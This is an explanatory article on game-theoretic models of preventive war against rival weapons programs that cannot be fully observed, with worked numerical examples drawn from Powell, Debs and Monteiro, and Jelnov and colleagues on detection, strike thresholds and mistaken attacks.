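# Preventive war against rival programs whose progress cannot be observed

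## Why a state attacks a program that is not yet finished

A preventive war is an attack that a state launches to stop a rival from becoming stronger in the future, rather than to stop an attack already under way. It can be a single air strike on a reactor or a full invasion. Weapons programs are a common reason for such wars. A state that fears a rival's program (the watching state) may prefer to fight while the rival (the suspected state) is still weak. But states tend to keep such programs secret, so the watching state may not know how far the program has got, or whether it exists at all. If it waits for proof, it may act too late. Much of the research on this choice uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The models rest on a few ideas, most of which need only arithmetic.

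### Prevention and preemption

The political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes preemptive from preventive attacks, two terms that politicians tend to conflate. In his account, a state preempts when it expects an attack at any moment and wants the advantage of striking first. It does not want war but feels that it has no choice. A state attacks preventively to stop its own relative decline, and it wants a war soon because it fears a war on worse terms later. Preemption is easier to defend legally, so governments use it to justify their attacks. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, for example, defended the 2026 attack on Iran as an answer to an "imminent threat". Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) rejected that defense because the United States had helped plan the Israeli strike that was supposed to trigger the threat.

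In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) illustrated preemptive war with two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce. States face the same problem only if the advantage of striking first is larger than the costs of war to both sides together. Fearon doubted that this happens often in its pure form. He did not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the value of striking first. He thought preventive motives were more common and more important, and quoted the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war".

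### A bargain that breaks down

War is hard to explain if states act rationally. Fighting kills people and destroys wealth, so there is less to share afterwards than before. The two sides could instead agree beforehand on the division they expect a war to produce, and keep what the war would have destroyed. One side's expectation of winning does not explain why they fight, because if both can see who would win, the likely loser should concede and the likely winner should accept.

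Fearon found two convincing explanations for why states fight when both would prefer a deal. One is private information. Each state has reason to misrepresent what it alone knows about its strength and resolve, so the two may fail to find the deal. The other is the commitment problem, of which preventive war is an example. Both states can see a deal they prefer to war, but one of them will have reason to break it later, and nothing can force that state to keep its word.

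A small example in the style of Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows how the deal fails. Suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year for ten years. If they fight this year, the weaker state has a 30 percent chance of winning. The winner takes all the income for the ten years, but the fighting destroys a fifth of it, leaving 800. War is worth 560 to the stronger state (70 percent of 800) and 240 to the weaker. Splitting the income 66 to 34 every year would give them 660 and 340, which is 100 more for each than war.

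Now suppose that from next year on the weaker state's chance of victory will be 70 percent. It could then expect 56 a year from fighting, so it will no longer settle for 34. To keep the peace, the other state will have to hand over at least 56 and live on at most 44. The rising state can see the danger and offer the whole of the first year's income, which is all it can offer now. But one year at 100 and nine years at 44 come to 496, and war now is worth 560 to the declining state. So the declining state attacks, even though the 66 to 34 split is still available and would leave both better off than war. That split would require the rising state to promise not to use its new strength, and from the second year on it would be foolish to keep the promise.

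Under Powell's general condition, war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what there is to divide minus what each side could secure by fighting. In the example, what the rising state can expect from war goes from 240 to 504 (nine years at 56), a shift of 264, while the surplus is 200. If its chance of victory had risen only to 60 percent, the first year's concession would have just covered the declining state's loss, and peace would have held. Speed matters as well as size, because a rising state can make up for a slow rise with a series of yearly concessions.

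Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, derives a further result from the same condition. For a given shift and surplus, war is more likely the weaker the rising state is at the start, because war against a weak opponent is more attractive. In the example, rises from 10 to 50 percent and from 30 to 70 percent are both shifts of 40 points, but the declining state gains 80 by attacking in the first case and 64 in the second.

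A declining state can have reason to attack even when neither state is greedy or malicious and both correctly judge who is stronger now and who will be stronger later. As Fearon stressed, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, rather than an attack. He used Germany in 1914 as an illustration. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, at the expense of their Austrian ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that there was no point in proposing it. Fearon did not think the preventive motive caused the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thought it made Berlin much more willing to risk war.

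### Power that grows and power that a state builds

In the example, the rising state becomes stronger without deciding to, as a country does when its economy outgrows its neighbor's. A weapons program is different, because somebody decides to start it. Economists call the first kind of change exogenous, meaning that it doesn't result from any choice in the model. A change that a state brings about by investing in arms is called endogenous.

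Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make, not from the economic growth that theorists of preventive war usually had in mind.

The Composite Index of National Capability, the most widely used measure of national power, mixes the two sorts of change. As Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* explains, the index averages a state's share of the world total in a given year across six indicators: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A government can decide to raise the last two, while the other four mostly follow the growth of its population and economy. None of the six counts nuclear weapons, so a state could acquire its first bomb and hardly move in the index. Military figures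 are also easy to get wrong. Correlates of War once found a typing error in the number of Russian soldiers for 2000, and correcting it lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. The index is therefore a poor guide to how often a secret program has upset the balance of power.

The distinction matters because a state can decline to build a weapon but can hardly decline to have a growing economy. Fearon had already noticed that a rising state may do well to limit its own new strength if that spares it an attack. This reason for restraint is stronger with arms, since a state gains nothing by starting a program if doing so provokes an attack that destroys it. Debs and Monteiro show that when the watching state can see every investment, the threat of attack deters the program and peace holds. A preventive war over arms therefore requires that the watching state be unable to see some of the investment.

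### What a rival can hide

A watching state can be ignorant of three quite different things, and each calls for a different model.

A state may not know whether a rival has invested in the weapon at all. Game theorists call such an investment a hidden action, and in 2003 the United States wrongly concluded that Iraq had made one. The rival considers how the watching state will respond when it decides whether to invest, so the probability that it is arming depends partly on the watching state's own policy. If the watching state is known to strike on slight suspicion, arming becomes less attractive and therefore less likely.

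When a program's stage is hidden, the watching state may be quite sure that the program exists and still not know how close it is to success. That depends partly on engineering and luck, and even the suspected state's own scientists may be unable to say how long the remaining work will take. The watching state therefore worries that it will fight a war over a program that would have failed by itself, or that it will wait until the weapon already works.

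The suspected state's type can also be hidden. Its type is what it wants, how strong it is, or how much it would endure to get its way, and this is the private information in Fearon's other explanation for war. Powell's reading of the 1930s suggests that learning more about a rival's type can make war more likely. In 1938 British officials did not know whether Hitler would be content with Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. As they learned more, Britain became surer that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and war came closer.

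Real cases mix all three. A government that suspects a hidden program usually also wonders how far along it is and what the rival intends to do with the result.

### The strike threshold

When a rival's action is hidden and the watching state makes a single decision, the level of certainty it needs before an attack makes sense is a simple fraction. This fraction follows from the payoffs that Debs and Monteiro (2016) set out in the corrected appendix to *Known Unknowns*.

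Suppose the two states divide something worth 1 today and something worth 1 tomorrow. A war today would leave the watching state with 0.5 of today's prize and the suspected state with 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is what the two together lose by fighting, and this is the cost of preventive war, C. In peace the suspected state accepts 0.3, since it could get no more by fighting, and the watching state keeps 0.7. If the suspected state arms in secret and nobody stops it, it will be able to insist on 0.7 tomorrow. The program therefore moves 0.4 from the watching state to the suspected one. This is the effect of arming, E. (A full treatment discounts tomorrow's values a little. The example leaves that out.)

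An attack today destroys any program and keeps tomorrow's division at 0.7 to 0.3. The watching state's total over the two days is then as follows.

| | The suspected state is not arming | The suspected state is arming |
|---|---|---|
| The watching state attacks | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The watching state waits | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The watching state does 0.2 better by waiting if there is no program and 0.2 better by attacking if there is one, so it should attack when it thinks a program is more likely than not. In general, it should attack when the probability of arming exceeds C/E. This strike threshold is 0.2/0.4 here, or 50 percent. If a new way of striking cut C to 0.1, the threshold would fall to 25 percent. If C were larger than E, the state should accept the weapon even if it were certain of the program.

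In peace, the watching state has to leave the suspected state only as much as that state could get by fighting, so the watching state keeps everything that both sides save by avoiding war. It gives up all of those savings if it attacks, which is why C includes the suspected state's losses as well as its own.

The threshold also implies that a state can launch a mistaken strike, an attack on a state that was not building the weapon, without panic or bad faith. Of the attacks that a perfectly rational state launches when it is 60 percent sure, four in ten will be mistaken. The arithmetic above also overstates the case for attacking, because it treats the strike as certain to work.

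The watching state should revise its initial estimate of 60 percent as evidence arrives. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how likely it was beforehand and how well it predicts what has been observed. Suppose the state's spies have an even chance of finding unmistakable proof if there is a program, and they find nothing. Out of 100 such cases, 60 would have a program, and the spies would miss it in 30 of them. The other 40 would have no program, so the spies would find nothing in all 40. The probability of a program is now 30 out of 70, or about 43 percent, which is below the threshold, so the state holds back. If the spies had only a one in ten chance of finding a real program, finding nothing would lower the probability only to 57 percent, and the state would attack without any evidence of a program.

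The watching state's first estimate of whether its rival is arming must allow for the fact that the rival is choosing whether to arm and can work through the same reasoning. Suppose the watching state has no intelligence at all. If the suspected state were sure to arm, the watching state would attack, and the investment would be wasted. If it were sure not to arm, the watching state would not attack, so the suspected state would be tempted to arm in secret. Neither course is stable once the other side expects it. Game theorists solve this problem with a mixed strategy, in which a state takes each of two actions with a definite probability so that its rival cannot predict which. The probability represents what a well-informed rival can reasonably believe, and does not imply that governments choose at random.

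Each state's probability has to make the other indifferent between its two options, because a state that preferred one would always take it. With the numbers above, the suspected state arms exactly half the time. If it armed more often, the watching state would always attack, and if it armed less often, the watching state never would. How often the suspected state arms therefore depends on what the watching state stands to lose, and how often the watching state attacks depends on what the suspected state would pay for the weapon and gain from it.

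## A hidden decision to arm and the decision to strike

Most states watching a rival have spies, satellites or inspectors that sometimes find proof of a program and sometimes miss it. Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* models this situation as a game and shows how good the intelligence must be to prevent war, and what happens when it isn't good enough.

### The moves

The game lasts two periods, today and tomorrow, and has four steps.

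1. The suspected state decides in secret whether to invest in the weapon. The investment costs k and pays off only tomorrow.
2. The watching state looks for evidence. If the suspected state has invested, the watching state finds proof with probability p, the detection probability. If there is no investment, it always finds nothing. Proof is therefore never wrong, but finding nothing is ambiguous.
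3. The watching state either attacks, which destroys any program, or offers a division of today's prize. The suspected state can accept the offer or fight.
4. Tomorrow the two states divide a second prize according to their strength by then. A suspected state that armed and escaped attack can insist on a larger share.

Each state knows the other's costs and gains. The only secret is the decision to invest.

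This example uses the same values as the earlier strike threshold, E = 0.4 and C = 0.2. It adds the cost of the weapon, k = 0.05, which is small compared with the weapon's benefit.

War cannot happen if either k or C is larger than E. When k is larger, the weapon costs more than it gains, so the suspected state doesn't build it. When only C is larger, the suspected state arms and the watching state accepts it. This counts as peace in the model, even though the suspected state ends up with the weapon. In the example, E is larger than both, so the suspected state wants the weapon and the watching state would fight to stop it.

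### Why a program in plain sight never starts

When p = 1, the watching state sees every investment, and the threat of attack deters the program. In the example, the threat is believable because the watching state would rather lose 0.2 in a war than 0.4 tomorrow. The suspected state therefore won't invest even 0.05 in a program that an attack is certain to destroy.

The size of the shift in power makes no difference to this argument. A bigger shift only makes the threat more believable. This differs from the older theory, in which a large and rapid enough shift causes war even when both sides can see it coming.

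David Lake, a political scientist who had written on the causes of the Iraq war, thought the model had turned a commitment problem into an information problem. Debs and Monteiro (2013) replied in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, an online exchange with him, that the two problems cannot be separated where arms are concerned. A state's inability to promise that it won't arm is dangerous only if it might arm without being caught in time.

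Peace does not require perfect detection. A state that arms in secret is making a bet. It pays k for certain and gains E only if the watching state misses the program, which happens with probability 1 − p. If the watching state always keeps the peace when it finds nothing, the bet is a bad one as long as

(1 − p)E ≤ k.

With E = 0.4 and k = 0.05, the watching state can miss at most one program in eight, so p must be at least 0.875. If p is lower, a state can hope to present its rival with a fait accompli, a change that is already complete when the rival discovers it.

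The line is high because the suspected state loses so little by being caught. In peace the watching state offers it 0.3, exactly what it would get from a war, so if it is attacked it loses only the program, on which it spent 0.05. If the weapon cost less, the watching state would need better intelligence. At k = 0.01, it would have to catch 97.5 percent of programs.

### Below the line

If p is lower than 0.875, both states use mixed strategies, for the same reason as when the watching state had no intelligence. The suspected state arms with probability q, and the watching state, when it finds nothing, refrains from striking with probability r. The two indifference conditions determine q and r.

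The suspected state pays k for certain. It gains E if the watching state misses the program, with probability 1 − p, and then also decides not to attack, with probability r. It is indifferent when k = (1 − p)rE, which gives

r = k / ((1 − p)E).

The watching state attacks whenever it finds proof. When it finds nothing, it has to estimate the chance that it has missed a program. By Bayes' rule this chance is q(1 − p)/(1 − qp), the share of missed programs among all the cases in which nothing turns up. The watching state is indifferent when that share equals the strike threshold, C/E. Solving for q gives

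q = 1 / (p + (1 − p)E/C).

With p = 0.5, q is two thirds and r is one quarter. In 300 repetitions of the game, the suspected state arms 200 times on average. The watching state finds proof in 100 of those cases and attacks. In the other 200 games it finds nothing. The suspected state has a missed program in 100 of these and no program in the other 100, so the watching state's suspicion is exactly at the 50 percent threshold. It keeps the peace in 50 of these games and attacks in 150. Half of those 150 attacks hit a state that was not arming. In total there are 250 wars, of which 75 are mistaken.

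The same calculation, using the formulas of Debs and Monteiro throughout, gives these results for other levels of detection:

| Detection probability p | Suspected state arms (q) | Watching state keeps the peace after finding nothing (r) | Probability of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.875 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25% | 0.833 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 62.5% | 0.792 | 8% |
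| 0.87 | 88% | 96% | 0.779 | under 1% |
| 0.875 or more | 0% | 100% | 0 | none |

The levels of these figures come from the numbers chosen for the example, not from history. War is so common in the example because the weapon costs little compared with what it might gain. A state can spend 0.05 on arming for a chance to gain 0.4, so to deter it, a watching state with no intelligence can hold back at most one time in eight. The direction of change and the sudden drop at the line also hold for other numbers.

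### Why better detection does so little until it does everything

Raising p, the chance that the watching state detects a program, from 0 to 0.8 lowers the probability of war by less than a tenth. The watching state never has proof when it attacks at p = 0, but it has proof in more than four wars out of five at p = 0.8. Attacks on mere suspicion become rare, but attacks on real programs take their place because the suspected state arms more often.

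A suspected state arms more when it is more likely to be caught, because a watching state with good spies is more reassured when they find nothing, and so more willing to keep the peace. A secret program that the spies miss is then more likely to survive. The suspected state's chance of completing the weapon rises from about 6 percent at p = 0 to about 10 percent at p = 0.8.

The political scientist William Spaniel pointed out that in a guessing game like this the watching state gets, on average, only what it would get from war. In the example that is 1.2 over the two periods, compared with 1.4 in a secure peace. The average stays at 1.2 for every detection probability p below 0.875. By this measure, better intelligence that raises p from 0 to 0.8 gains the state nothing, while raising p from 0.8 to 0.875 gains it the full 0.2. At 0.875 the state can safely trust every report that finds nothing,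 because its rival no longer has a reason to arm in secret.

The formulas also refine a claim that Debs and Monteiro made to Lake, that war becomes more likely as its cost falls relative to the shift in power. The claim is right about whether war is possible, since war requires C to be below E. It is also right when the shift grows. With p = 0.5, doubling E to 0.8 raises the probability of war from 83 to 90 percent. But if the shift stays the same and the watching state finds a less costly way to strike, so that C falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the probability of war falls slightly, from 83 to 80 percent. The suspected state arms less often because it knows that its rival now needs less suspicion to attack. The share of wars that are mistaken, however, rises from 30 to 56 percent.

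### When the game does not end tomorrow

Debs and Monteiro extend their two-period model to a game with no last period. In this version, a suspected state that completes the weapon keeps it permanently. A preventive war prevents the suspected state from arming for N periods, after which it can try again. Debs and Monteiro call N the effectiveness of a preventive war.

A war now costs C once but buys several years of safety, so the watching state has to spread the cost over those years. If δ is the value today of a payment of 1 next year, the yearly cost of war comes to

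C(1 − δ) / (1 − δ^(N+1)).

An attack can be worthwhile only if the yearly effect of arming is larger than this.

In this example, the weapon has a smaller but permanent effect, moving 0.04 of each year's prize from the watching state to the suspected state. Next year's money is worth 0.9 of this year's, so the yearly effect is 0.036. The costs are still C = 0.2 and k = 0.05, and the watching state's intelligence catches only one program in ten. The table shows the results for strikes of different effectiveness. The probability of war is for any year in which the suspected state is free to start a program.

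| Years without a program after a strike (N) | Yearly cost of war | Suspected state arms | Probability of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.049 | always | 0 | none |
| 9 | 0.031 | 39% | 85.2% | 60% |
| 19 | 0.023 | 16% | 84.8% | 84% |

A strike that would delay armament by four years is not worth the losses, so the suspected state arms and the watching state accepts it. A nine-year delay makes a strike worth launching, and war becomes possible. With a nineteen-year delay, war is a little less likely in any given year, because the suspected state arms less often and the watching state catches fewer real programs. The fall is small here because the watching state's intelligence is so poor that it catches few programs anyway. A larger share of the wars are also mistaken. Debs and Monteiro prove that, in general, more effective strikes make war possible in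 more cases, but less frequent in those cases and more often mistaken. As with a strike that brings smaller losses, the watching state needs less suspicion before attacking when an attack is a better bargain.

So far the states in the long game have based their choices only on their present situation. They could also make an agreement that depends on what each has done in the past. The watching state would pay the suspected state extra every year not to arm, and the deal would end as soon as either side broke it or the watching state found proof of a program.

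Such a deal has to satisfy both sides. The suspected state needs a yearly payment of at least

((1 − p)E − (1 − δ)k) / (p + (1 − p)δ),

where E is now the yearly effect. The top line is what it could expect to gain each year by cheating, less the yearly share of the weapon's cost. The bottom line allows for the payments that a cheat would lose, at once if the watching state caught it and from the next year if not. In the example with N = 9 the payment comes to about 0.030. The watching state, for its part, will pay no more than the yearly cost of the war it is avoiding, discounted by a year because the war would come only in the year after it stopped paying. That is about 0.028. The two states narrowly fail to agree, even though both would be better off with a deal than with a constant risk of war.

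Patience makes a deal harder to reach here, whereas in many repeated games it solves this kind of problem because states that care enough about the future won't risk a good relationship for a quick gain. A patient suspected state puts more value on a weapon that it will keep for good, so it asks for more. The watching state faces payments every year, so the more patient it is, the more attractive it finds fighting once and then paying nothing for nine years. If both states cared about next year almost as much as this year, the suspected state would ask for about 0.036 a year and the watching state would offer only about 0.020. Debs and Monteiro show that a deal may be impossible however patient the two states become.

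Patience also makes it harder to keep the peace by deterrence alone. The suspected state pays for the weapon once but benefits every year, so even a small chance of escaping notice is worth the money. In the example, the watching state would have to catch about 86 percent of programs before the suspected state would give up the weapon without being paid to do so.

However, better detection helps more in the long game than in the short one, because it can make a deal possible well before it is good enough to deter arming by itself. If the watching state caught two programs in ten instead of one, the suspected state would settle for about 0.026, which is less than the watching state is willing to offer, so peace would be possible.

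### Buying off the suspected state

Spaniel thought Debs and Monteiro had given these bargains too little attention. A state that arms can expect a certain share of the prize afterward, so the watching state can offer it that share in advance, minus what it saves by not building. The suspected state then gains nothing by arming, and the watching state can trust it not to arm without being able to see what it does. The bargain fails only if the watching state would have to concede so much that it would rather fight.

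The payment that the suspected state demands for not arming depends on how much the weapon costs to build. If building is cheap, it demands too much, so the watching state must again guess whether its rival is arming, and the rival must guess whether it will be attacked. If building costs somewhat more, the suspected state accepts a payment that the watching state can afford, and both are better off. A state can therefore benefit, up to a point, when its own weapons program becomes more expensive.

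Inspections are useful for this reason even when inspectors can't be sure of finding everything. They make the best and cheapest places to build a weapon unusable, which raises its cost. In the example with N = 9, raising that cost from 0.05 to about 0.073 would reduce the suspected state's demand to what the watching state will offer. If a strike delayed the weapon by nineteen years instead, the cost would have to rise to about 0.14, because a watching state with a better military option offers less.

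Debs and Monteiro replied that bargaining over a program was worth more study, but they defended their own view that inspections help mainly by providing information. Inspections that are informative enough make the threat of war credible, which stops the program. The two views are easy to combine because the chance of detection, p, and the price of the weapon, k, appear in the same condition for peace. In the two-period game, (1 − p)E must be no larger than k, so a watching state that catches 80 percent of programs can meet the condition either by catching 87.5 percent or by raising the price of the weapon from 0.05 to 0.08. A real inspection regime probably does some of each.

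Their reply also made the stronger claim that fear of missing a future program might be enough to cause a war even if the watching state knew that no program existed today. The formal game does not support this. In Debs and Monteiro's proofs, a watching state that is certain its rival is not arming this year does better by waiting, even if it expects war afterwards, because it gets one more year of peace and can still attack the next year. The model would need an added feature, such as an opportunity to strike that is about to disappear, for fear of a future program alone to cause a war.

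### How much rests on the assumptions

In this game, proof of a program is always correct, so a mistaken war happens only when the watching state finds nothing and attacks anyway. Real intelligence services sometimes report programs that do not exist. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) allows a report to be wrong in either direction, so the watching state can't treat even a positive report as proof.

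A strike in the model also works every time. The long game relaxes this assumption only partly, because a strike still stops the program for a fixed number of years that both sides know in advance. But when Debs and Monteiro argued against an attack on Iran in 2013, they wrote that a limited strike was very unlikely to end its nuclear program and might even intensify it.

Suppose that in the two-period example a strike destroys the program only four times in five, at the same cost. If there is a program, attacking now saves the watching state 0.32 on average rather than 0.4, so it must be 62.5 percent sure that a program exists before it attacks, up from 50 percent. But the suspected state now has a one in five chance of completing the weapon even after an attack. That chance is worth 0.08 to it, more than the 0.05 the program costs, so it will arm even when its rival can see the program,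 and the rival will attack. Unreliable strikes can therefore make war certain even under perfect transparency. The result that visible programs never start holds only if a strike nearly always succeeds, or if the weapon is so expensive that a small chance of keeping it is not worth the money.

In Debs and Monteiro's game, only one side arms. The watching state can attack or make an offer, but it cannot respond to a suspected program by building up its own forces. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, had already studied the case in which both states invest before they bargain. Neither state has any secrets at the start, but each has reason to keep the other uncertain about how strong it has become, even though this creates a risk of war. Uncertainty about arms can therefore arise even when the case is not one of a weak state facing a strong one. Their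 result also suggests that detection depends partly on the states' choices. Debs and Monteiro treat p as fixed, but a state can spend money to hide its arms and its rival can spend money to find them.

Readers probably find the mixed strategy the hardest assumption to accept, and one of Lake's objections in his exchange with Debs and Monteiro concerns it. In the model, a watching state that has found nothing is indifferent between war and peace. Lake argued that the American officials who decided to invade Iraq were completely convinced that it had a program, so in practice they acted on full information that was wrong. Debs and Monteiro replied that the officials were not certain whether Iraq was arming and doubted that they would catch a later attempt in time.

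This reply allows for doubt but does not show that it was the amount of doubt the model requires. A better defense of mixed strategies in general is that each government may have private reasons for leaning one way or the other, such as a leader's mood or an estimate of casualties. Its rival cannot see these reasons, so each looks unpredictable to the other. A single case can hardly confirm or refute such a theory, and Debs and Monteiro said that theories like theirs rarely predict specific events.

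Some of the results depend on the mixing more than others. As long as states avoid obviously bad bets, war needs a shift in power larger than the losses from fighting, and a program won't start if the chance of hiding it is too small to justify the investment. The finding that better detection leads to more arming requires a much stronger assumption, that the suspected state notices its rival has become more trusting and adjusts its own behavior just enough to cancel the improvement. A state that instead became more afraid of being caught would arm less as detection improved, and the probability of war could then fall steadily rather than all at once.

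## How the accuracy of intelligence changes the odds of a strike

In Jelnov and colleagues' game, intelligence can miss a program, as in Debs and Monteiro's, but it can also report a bomb that does not exist. The suspected state can prove its innocence but may not want to.

### The moves and the payoffs

The suspected state moves first and has three choices. It can build the bomb in secret, refrain from building but keep its sites closed, or refrain and open its sites to inspectors, which rules out an attack. Building here includes coming within a year or two of a bomb. If the sites stay closed, the watching state receives a report of either a bomb or no bomb. The report's accuracy, α, is the probability that it is right, and is the same whether or not there is a bomb. A report with an accuracy of one half is no better than a coin toss. Both states know α. The watching state then decides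 whether to attack, and an attack always destroys the bomb if there is one.

The model gives each state a value between 0 and 1 for every outcome. The numbers here come from Jelnov and colleagues' worked example.

| Outcome | Suspected state | Watching state |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| No bomb, no attack | w1 = 0.15 | 1 |
| No bomb, attack | r1 = 0.1 | r2 = 0.2 |
| Bomb, attack | 0 | w2 = 0.7 |
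| No bomb, sites open | w1 minus the cost of opening | 1 |

This suspected state wants the bomb very badly, because it values peace without one at only 0.15. The watching state loses legitimacy if it attacks an innocent country, but it would still rather make that mistake than let its rival keep a bomb. Attacking lowers its payoff by 0.8 if there is no bomb and raises it by 0.7 if there is one. Its strike threshold is therefore 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 percent.

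Opening its sites to inspectors can hurt a regime by making it look weak at home or by showing its other enemies that it is unarmed. Only the suspected state knows how large this loss would be. An innocent state opens its sites if it would lose less by doing so than it expects to lose from a mistaken attack, which is the chance of an attack times 0.05 (w1 minus r1). In the example, 90 percent of suspected states would lose more than 0.05 by opening, so they would rather suffer a certain attack than let the inspectors in. The other 10 percent would lose 0.015, so they open if the chance of a mistaken attack is above 30 percent.

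### The critical accuracy

Suppose the watching state simply followed its reports, attacking after every report of a bomb and never after a report of none. A state that built the bomb would escape with probability 1 − α and get 1. A state that stayed innocent behind closed doors would get w1 when the report was right and r1 when it was wrong. The two choices are equally good when

1 − α = αw1 + (1 − α)r1,

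which gives a critical accuracy of

α = (1 − r1) / (1 − r1 + w1).

In the example this is 0.9/1.05, or about 86 percent. (The published example prints 0.818, a slip that changes nothing in what follows.)

If accuracy is below this value, attacking only after reports of a bomb would not deter the suspected state, because too many programs would go undetected. The watching state therefore attacks after every report of a bomb and also after some reports of no bomb. If accuracy is above the critical value, attacking after every report of a bomb would deter the suspected state from ever building one. Every such report would then be a false alarm, and the watching state would have no reason to act on it. But if it ignored these reports, its rival would have reason to build. The watching state therefore uses a mixed strategy, never attacking after a report of no bomb and sometimes holding back after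 a report of a bomb.

The critical accuracy depends only on how the suspected state values peace, the bomb and a mistaken attack, not on the watching state's own payoffs. If peace without the bomb were worth 0.7 to that state instead of 0.15, the critical accuracy would be only 56 percent. If r1 were at least as large as 1 − w1, meaning that the suspected state had at least as much to lose by being caught as by passing up a safe chance to build, any intelligence better than a coin toss would be enough for the cautious pattern.

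### Reports that are right four times in five

At an accuracy of 80 percent, if the watching state follows its reports, a state that builds gets 0.2 on average and a closed but innocent state gets 0.14. To remove the advantage of building, the watching state must also attack after some share y of its reports of no bomb. These extra attacks reduce a builder's average payoff by 0.2y, since one program in five gets such a report. They reduce an innocent state's payoff by only 0.04y, because four innocent states in five get the report but an attack takes just 0.05 from each. The two payoffs are equal when 0.2 − 0.2y = 0.14 − 0.04y, which gives y = 0.375.

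The watching state is willing to randomize in this way only if it puts the chance of a bomb at exactly 53 percent after a report that there is none. This requires about 82 percent of the closed states to be building one.

A closed but innocent state now faces an attack half the time, because an attack follows every false alarm (20 percent of reports) and three eighths of the correct reports. That risk is above the 30 percent threshold for states with a low cost of opening, so they let the inspectors in. The equivalent cutoff in cost is half of 0.05, or 0.025. The published example gives 0.333, which does not match its own formula, but the low-cost states open under either figure.

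In 1,300 cases, 130 states open their sites and 1,170 keep them closed. Of the closed states, 960 build and 210 do not. The watching state's intelligence detects 768 of the programs and misses 192. It wrongly reports programs in 42 of the other closed states and clears 168. The watching state attacks all 810 reported states and three eighths of the 360 cleared ones. That makes 945 attacks, or 73 percent of all cases. Of these attacks, 105, or about 11 percent, hit states with no program.

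In 63 of the 105 mistaken attacks, the watching state attacked even though its intelligence had correctly reported no bomb. Jelnov and colleagues consider this the most disturbing result of their example. It can occur even when both sides act rationally, because the watching state knows that more than half of the states cleared by its intelligence are building a bomb and that sparing them all would encourage more to build.

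### Reports that are right nine times in ten

Now suppose the payoffs stay the same but accuracy rises to 90 percent, which is above the critical value. If the watching state attacked after every alarm and only then, building would be worth 0.1 and not building 0.145, so nobody would build. The watching state can therefore let a few alarms pass, and it attacks after 95 percent of them. It is willing to let some pass only if an alarm leaves it 53 percent sure of a bomb. With reports this accurate, that happens when only 11 percent of states are building. In 1,300 cases, there would be about 132 true alarms and 115 false ones.

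The low-cost states also change their behavior. A closed but innocent state now faces an attack less than 10 percent of the time, well under the 30 percent at which opening is worth its cost, so all 1,300 keep their sites closed. The conditions of Jelnov and colleagues give these results:

| Out of 1,300 cases | Accuracy 80% | Accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|
| States that open their sites | 130 | 0 |
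| States that build | 960 | 146 |
| Closed but innocent states | 210 | 1,154 |
| Attacks on states with a bomb | 840 | 125 |
| Mistaken attacks | 105 | 110 |
| Bombs that survive | 120 | 21 |

The probability of an attack falls from 73 to 18 percent, and far fewer bombs survive. But the number of mistaken attacks hardly changes, because each innocent state that refuses inspection is much safer but more than five times as many innocent states refuse. Mistaken attacks therefore rise from 11 to 47 percent of all attacks.

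The same conditions give the pattern at other levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy | Suspected state builds | Watching state attacks | Share of attacks that are mistaken | Mistaken attacks as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 78% | 35% | 28% |
| 80% | 74% | 73% | 11% | 8% |
| 85% | 87% | 77% | 4% | 3% |
| 90% | 11% | 18% | 47% | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 47% | 1% |

As in Debs and Monteiro's game, better intelligence leads to more building below the critical accuracy, because the watching state puts more trust in reports of no bomb. At the critical accuracy, the building rate drops suddenly from 87 to 16 percent.

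The watching state never does worse with better intelligence as long as the same states keep opening their sites. Jelnov and colleagues state this without the condition, but their own example has an exception. When accuracy passes about 84 percent, slightly before the critical value, the low-cost states stop opening their sites and some of them build. The watching state's average result is therefore a little lower at 85 percent accuracy (0.63) than at 80 percent (0.65), though it rises to 0.89 at 90 percent.

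### What false alarms change

In Debs and Monteiro's model, which has no false alarms, better detection lowers both the chance of war and the share of wars that are mistaken. In the model used here, the mistaken share also falls as accuracy improves, but only up to the critical accuracy. Above that level, the watching state attacks only after a report of a bomb, and the suspected state builds just often enough to leave the watching state 53 percent sure after such a report. The other 47 percent of attacks are mistaken whether the accuracy is 90 or 99 percent, because real programs become rarer as the reports improve. Attacks also become rare, so the mistaken share alone is a misleading measure of danger.

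False alarms also explain why war never disappears completely in this game, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's it disappears once detection is good enough. A threat to attack on proof of arming is believable even if no state ever arms, but a threat to attack on an alarm that may be false is believable only if some alarms are true, which requires some states to be building weapons.

The two kinds of error therefore do not matter equally. Jelnov and colleagues give them the same rate, but their conditions are simple to solve with different rates. In the 90 percent case, the intelligence misses one program in ten and raises a false alarm about one innocent state in ten. Reducing the rate of missed programs to 2 percent, with the false alarm rate unchanged, would lower the probability of an attack only from 18 to 17 percent. Reducing the false alarm rate to 2 percent instead would lower it to 4 percent,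 and only 2.5 percent of states would build. When false alarms are rare, the threat of attack stays believable even if few states have programs. A watching state whose intelligence is already good therefore gains much more from checking its alarms than from searching for programs it has missed.

### Why an innocent state may welcome spies and refuse inspectors

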